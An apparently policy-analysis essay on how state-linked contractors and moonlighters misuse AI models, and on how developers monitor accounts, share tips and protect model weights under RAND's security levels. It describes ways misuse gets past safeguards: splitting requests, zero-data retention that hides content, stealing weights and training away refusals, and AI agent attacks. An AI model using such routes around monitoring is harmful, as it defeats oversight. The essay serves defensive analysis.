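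### Monitoring across sessions and companies

Many harmful projects consist of requests that no filter could reasonably block. Anthropic found two Iranian units that used 16 accounts to build surveillance tools. Claude refused their explicit requests to profile people, but the safeguards let through many requests for the software itself. The units shared no staff or code, and an analyst who looked at either one alone might have seen only a team of software developers. Investigators connected them because both were building tools for the same central system, which stored subjects' beliefs, criminal records and social media accounts. They concluded with high confidence that both units belonged to Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies.

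Records of past sessions can reveal a patron when a single request can't. One user (GTG-84002) ran a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood through about 300 fake social media accounts, wrote testimony for others to deliver at the United Nations, and compiled files on members of the European Parliament. A lobbyist or an activist could have done any one of these things, but the user loaded the same instructions into hundreds of sessions, which named senior officials of the United Arab Emirates as the intended recipients. Anthropic linked the operation to that government with high confidence. The Russian purchasing manager's price requests also looked ordinary until investigators read the manager's briefings to a director, which described how the orders would get around European export controls.

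Patrons show up in such records because their employees and contractors have to report to them. A moonlighter doesn't report to anyone and has good reason to keep any client's name out of the conversation. Monitoring can still reveal that an approved user has started attacking companies outside the agreed job. Guru and colleagues want detection to focus on how attackers link many steps rather than on how many techniques they try.

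Sharing information between companies helps when an operation is spread across several companies' models. A Chinese studio (GTG-15001) built more than 20 dating apps and had Claude play over 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The studio used other companies' models to suggest replies for its human workers and to make profile pictures. Claude's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and no single conversation showed that the studio was deceiving its customers for money. Anthropic passed its findings to the other companies, which could each have seen only part of the scheme.

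Anthropic has also acted on tips from others. OpenAI warned it about someone who kept returning to OpenAI's platform after being removed, and Anthropic then found an account that was writing batches of 50 fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics. The person used the same method to advertise shops, and Anthropic found no evidence of a government client. A tip from investigators at All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to the Russian operator at the radio station in Bangui. The investigators knew the station's history and the people involved, which Anthropic would not have learned from the text of its broadcasts.

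Monitoring depends on knowing which messages belong to which person. The account behind the smallpox-family application belonged to a reseller and carried tens of thousands of messages from more than a dozen unrelated customers in a few days. An analyst who took it for one user might have attributed all of those messages to a single institute. Sharing such a mistaken conclusion could also get an innocent scientist banned by several companies at once.

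Some customers pay for zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store their conversations and can't review them later. The biology platform used such a service to hide its content. OpenAI doesn't include this option in Daybreak by default. Anthropic requires members of its cyber programme to let it keep their data, but exempts some organisations for internal work. Banks and hospitals have good reasons to want that exemption, since their security teams handle confidential records. A contractor for an intelligence service would want it too, and could truthfully cite confidentiality.

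## Protecting model weights and deterring attackers

Identity checks, bans and filters protect a model only while it runs on computers that the developer or its cloud partners control. A thief who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere, train away its refusals and use it without monitoring. RAND (2024) estimated that running the models of the time cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. It also knew of at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its day.

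Good security can stop attackers from stealing model weights, and fear of punishment can deter them from trying. Both approaches require deciding which attackers to plan for.

### Five security levels

The RAND report that introduced the capacity tiers OC1 to OC5 also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is the protection a developer needs against operations at the tier with the same number. For example, a developer at SL3 can probably defeat the crime syndicates and insiders of OC3.

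To work out what each level requires, RAND's team listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribing employees and breaking in with weapons. With outside experts, it rated how feasible each method was for each tier of attacker on a scale of 1 to 5. It then put each defence in the lowest level whose tier scored above 1 for the method that the defence counters. Eight methods are realistic only for OC4 or OC5, so a developer concerned only with attackers up to OC3 can ignore them.

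| Level | Operations it should withstand | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | Multifactor logins and ordinary cloud security |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic efforts (OC2) | Weights only on servers, never on staff laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | A restricted interface to the weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
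| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, occasional integrity tests for staff, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions (OC5) | No connection to outside networks except for production use, eight independent layers |

According to RAND, no developer could reach SL5 in 2024, and reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a later paper by the RAND report's lead author, Nevo, proposes a national programme to reach SL5, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets out a first version of the detailed requirements.

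Matching security levels to attacker tiers only works if attackers fit on a single scale. RAND combined money, expertise, staff, infrastructure and existing access into one ranking, in which each tier has all the abilities of the tiers below. Hybrids fit this ranking poorly. A moonlighter may have an intelligence agency's malware but no colleagues, and an employee may have permission to open the weights but no money or hacking skill. RAND acknowledges that the ranking is a simplification and advises readers to adapt their defences if their likely attacker differs from the tier.

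RAND put insiders in the same tier as crime syndicates because a robust defence against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap. SL3 therefore includes both sets of measures. SL2 does not cover insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a developer at that level.

The ratings also describe one operation at a time. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, ten independent attempts have about a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one theft. A contractor paid by results has a reason to keep trying, and so do its competitors.

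### Google DeepMind's inference

In September 2025, Google used the tiers to choose a security level for models that could help people make CBRN weapons. It recommended SL2. The reasoning has five steps, two of which Google left unstated:

1. Actors with low to medium resources gain the most from the model's help with these weapons.
2. Such actors are unlikely to be able to steal the weights at the level of OC3.
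3. (Unstated) The actors who gain the most account for most of the added danger.
4. (Unstated) They would have to steal the weights themselves.
5. SL2, which protects against OC2, is therefore enough.

Google called SL2 a minimum and said its own security might often be higher. As a reason for more protection, it said a leak could be highly damaging because defences against some of these weapons are hard to build.

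The claim that non-experts gain the most from AI was common in 2025, when the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* described an emerging consensus around help for non-experts. That claim looks weaker now. Zhang notes that by February 2026 Anthropic could not rule out that one of its models would help moderately resourced state programmes. Half-trained groups may gain more than beginners do. The added danger also depends on how often each group attacks and how much harm it causes. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes its estimates of that harm as "highly uncertain" because there is so little data.

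The claim about who can steal weights is also becoming less reliable. RAND rated what attackers could do in 2024, and Nevo expects AI to make attackers with few resources increasingly capable. Otto describes an attack in which hackers linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole one developer's access token and, about three hours later, controlled the victim's entire cloud system.

Even if both claims hold, the groups seeking weapons may not have to steal the weights themselves. An intelligence service could steal the model and let a low-skilled group it sponsors use it, even though the group could never take the weights on its own. Google's conclusion may still be right in this case, because a state that gives a group the means to start an epidemic can't count on the group to spare the state's own people. Patrons tend to restrain their proxies when an attack could hurt the patron, so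 a state seems more likely to share a stolen model for hacking than for biological weapons.

A contractor who resells is a bigger problem for the inference, because the thief doesn't need to want a weapon. A leading model is valuable to any competitor of the company that made it, so a firm like i-Soon could steal the weights first and look for buyers later. As an invented example, if weapon-seekers have a 0.1 per cent chance a year of stealing the weights themselves, profit-seeking thieves have a 2 per cent chance, and one in ten of the thefts for profit eventually puts a copy in weapon-seekers' hands, then weapon-seekers are twice as likely to get the weights through a profit-seeking thief (0.2 per cent a year) as by their own theft. The first seller may refuse to deal with extremists or charge more than they can pay, but any buyer can copy the weights and pass them on.

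Insiders are a counterexample to the claim about ability, because access can make up for a lack of skill. RAND includes disgruntled employees in OC3, even though they may have few resources. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), which studied research secrets rather than weights, reports that experts rated threats involving people, such as recruiting staff, as highly feasible at every tier. Weights are easier to guard than ideas, because an employee can't repeat terabytes of numbers in conversation, but SL2 was not designed to stop an employee from copying them.

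Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, is the latest listed on Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* page. It keeps the sentence about OC3 almost word for word, but Google now recommends "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government. These may include a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks, and exercises that imitate the most capable hacking groups. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the higher standard but notes that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement.

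The new level addresses much of the danger from insiders and from contractors who steal for themselves. Its added measures target roughly the attackers that the old sentence treats as unlikely, so the two fit poorly together. The new level also doesn't mention states, so a group backed by an intelligence service could still get the weights.

### Attackers outside the commitments

Google leaves state operations out because it thinks stronger security is probably not worth the harm to innovation. It accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks, but still recommends only security level 2+ for such a model because it expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage from a theft.

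Anthropic has been more explicit about whom it excludes. In the May 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic said its ASL-3 security standard should protect against criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees. The standard did not have to stop state programmes that target the company specifically, or a small number of non-state groups with state-level resources or backing that can build new attacks from unknown software flaws. Anthropic had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but this version excluded any insider who was sophisticated or state-compromised.

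Anthropic's reason for excluding the strongest outside attackers resembled Google's inference. It expected further tests to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase the harm these attackers could do. But no published uplift trial has tested a non-state group with a state's backing, so there is little evidence for excluding such groups.

In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve on the ASL-3 protections, so the 2025 scope still gives an idea of the minimum. For models that could replace world-leading weapons specialists, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, but it doesn't promise to meet that standard if other developers don't. For models that can automate AI research, it recommends also protecting against malicious employees, up to and including the chief executive. Anthropic's own promises at that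 level include researching defences against the world's best-resourced attackers and keeping comprehensive logs of its AI development work.

Under the 2025 scope, whether the standard covers a contractor depends on the job. If a firm like i-Soon tried to steal Claude's weights on its own initiative with ordinary phishing emails, it would count as a criminal gang or a corporate spy, and the standard should protect against it. If a ministry ordered the same theft, the firm would be part of a state programme that targets Anthropic, and the standard would not cover it. A moonlighter who uses an agency's secret software flaws is harder to classify, because no state ordered the theft but the tools are as good as a state's. The intrusion might look the same to Anthropic's security staff in all three cases.

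Contractors also complicate an exemption in Anthropic's July 2026 policy, under which actors in a credible safety regime need not treat each other as threats to their weights. A government could join such a regime in good faith while one of its contractors steals weights, hoping the government will buy them.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers security separately from its risk tiers. The "small organizations" in its cyber tier are therefore groups the model might help, not necessarily the strongest weight thieves OpenAI plans to stop.

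Even if a model's weights were perfectly protected, competitors could still copy some of its abilities by training their own models on huge numbers of its answers.

### What charges, sanctions and exposure have done

States hold back mainly because other states might retaliate, and criminals because the police might arrest them. A hybrid adversary with a state patron may fear neither, because its patron won't arrest it and the victim's government may hesitate to retaliate against a state that might not have ordered the attack.

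i-Soon suffered about as much exposure as a contractor can, first from the 2024 leak and then from the American charges of March 2025. But the charges came with no arrests, and China's decision after the leak to keep government contracts secret protects the trade from further exposure.

At least one of i-Soon's competitors carried on after the charges. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a contractor group, which the FBI calls QTFY, that built a platform for scanning networks and a relay for hiding the origin of traffic. The group worked for a Nanjing company whose clients included the Ministry of State Security and the Chinese military. It started in May 2018 and was still active in June 2026, fifteen months after the i-Soon charges, when it made an unsuccessful attempt on an American election system. In August the US Justice Department seized the internet domains behind the group's tools.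 A seizure can interrupt a group's work even if it deters no one, though the group may be able to rebuild under new domains.

Criminal charges did not stop APT41, the Chinese group that combined espionage with theft from game companies. The United States charged five alleged members in 2020. Mandiant reported in 2022 that the group had since broken into the networks of at least six American state governments.

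Sanctions hurt Evil Corp, the Russian ransomware gang with ties to the FSB, but did not close it down. After the US Treasury sanctioned the gang in December 2019, American victims who paid it a ransom risked breaking the law. According to Britain's National Crime Agency, members abandoned online accounts and restricted their movements. But the gang also wrote several new kinds of ransomware, and a senior member began using LockBit, another gang's ransomware. A victim who sees another gang's ransomware may not realise that any ransom would go to someone under sanctions.

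Criminal charges matter more to hackers who are outside the territory of the state that backs them. Italian police arrested Xu Zewei, the alleged Hafnium contractor, in Milan, and Canadian police arrested Karim Baratov, who lived in Canada. Other hackers may now avoid travelling abroad, which limits their lives but also makes them more dependent on the state that protects them.

Exposure could deter moonlighters more than contractors, because it may reveal the moonlighters' side work to their employer. When American agencies reported in 2024 that Iran's government had probably not approved Pioneer Kitten's ransomware work, they also told that government about the work. There seems to be no public evidence of whether it punished anyone.

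Charges and sanctions may still prevent some attacks, but this effect is hard to measure. Students who decide against a career at a firm like i-Soon don't announce it, and nobody knows how many more victims Evil Corp would have had without the sanctions. But the known cases suggest that these measures make it harder for a protected group to operate more often than they end its attacks.

### Pressing the patron

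A patron's protection can also give other governments a way to reach the group. American police could not raid the REvil ransomware gang in Russia, but the FSB did, apparently at American request. Russia presumably saw some benefit in cooperating, though the cooperation ended soon after it invaded Ukraine.

Pressuring a patron is less useful when it has little control over the group it backs. After the GRU stopped backing the hacktivist group CARR, some CARR members continued attacking industrial equipment. If the United States had persuaded the GRU to withdraw its money, the result might have been similar. Russia could have arrested any members in Russia, but that would have taken more effort than ending a subscription to a DDoS service.

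To deter contractors, a government could press the state that hires them to change what it buys. If China's ministries refused data that nobody had ordered, firms like i-Soon would lose their main reason to hack on speculation. Beijing would not have to supervise every firm, but it would have to control the dozens of bureaus that buy from them, and an officer in one city may want data that the central government would rather not have.

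A moonlighter's employer may already have reasons to stop the thefts, such as the risk to its secret tools. Another government may therefore only need to show it evidence of the thefts, without threatening it. Evidence won't help if the employer already tolerates the side job, as the FBI says China's government did with APT41.

### Slow and uncertain attribution

A threat of punishment deters only if an attack makes the punishment more likely. A state that expects others to blame it whatever it does has less reason to hold back. The cost that an attack adds is

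(chance of punishment after attacking − chance of punishment without attacking) × cost of the punishment

Suppose retaliation would do a state 100 units of harm and an attack would bring it 50 units of benefit. If investigators blame a guilty state 60 per cent of the time and never blame an innocent one, the expected harm from attacking is 60, so the state holds back. Now suppose that its contractors and moonlighting employees use its tools for their own attacks, so that investigators blame the state 20 per cent of the time even when it has ordered nothing. Ordering an attack then raises its expected harm from 20 to 60. That increase of 40 is less than the benefit of 50, so the state attacks.

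Delay weakens the threat of both arrest and retaliation. The i-Soon indictment covers acts going back to 2016, and police arrested Xu more than four years after the Exchange campaign. By then a contractor has already spent the money, and the government that wants to retaliate may have other priorities in its relations with the state it blames.

After an attack by a hybrid adversary, investigators have to find out who broke in and who ordered it. Prosecutors can charge the hacker without knowing who ordered the attack, but a government that retaliates without knowing could punish a state that wasn't involved.

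Lee, a deputy director at the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, argues that AI is making Chinese operations harder to trace and punish. Anthropic and OpenAI report on criminals and spies who misuse their models, but Lee says the companies behind Chinese models do not. Hackers are turning to Chinese models because they are cheap and have weak safeguards.

One of Lee's examples is a July 2026 attack on Taiwan's government. The attackers assembled AI agents from two open-source frameworks. Over four days, up to eight of these agents mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream, the Israeli security company that described the attack, could not determine which model the agents used. Lee also cites the Taiwanese firm TeamT5, which found that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after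 handing reconnaissance and malware development to DeepSeek and other open-source models.

But an AI company's records are only one source of evidence. TeamT5 linked its attackers to both the Chinese state and DeepSeek, apparently without a report from DeepSeek. Google has found that current AI attack frameworks leave traces that make attacks easier to detect. In the i-Soon case, prosecutors knew the defendants' names but could not punish them because they were out of reach in China, and AI agents do little to change that.

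Lee's worry is more convincing when it comes to identifying who gave the order. Symantec suspected a moonlighter in the RA World case because the thief used a distinctive espionage toolkit. If a ministry, its contractors and its moonlighting staff all ran the same free AI agents on the same downloaded model, their tools would no longer help investigators tell them apart. Messages and payments could still help, as Xu's alleged reports to his officers did, but investigators often don't get those until there is a leak or an arrest.
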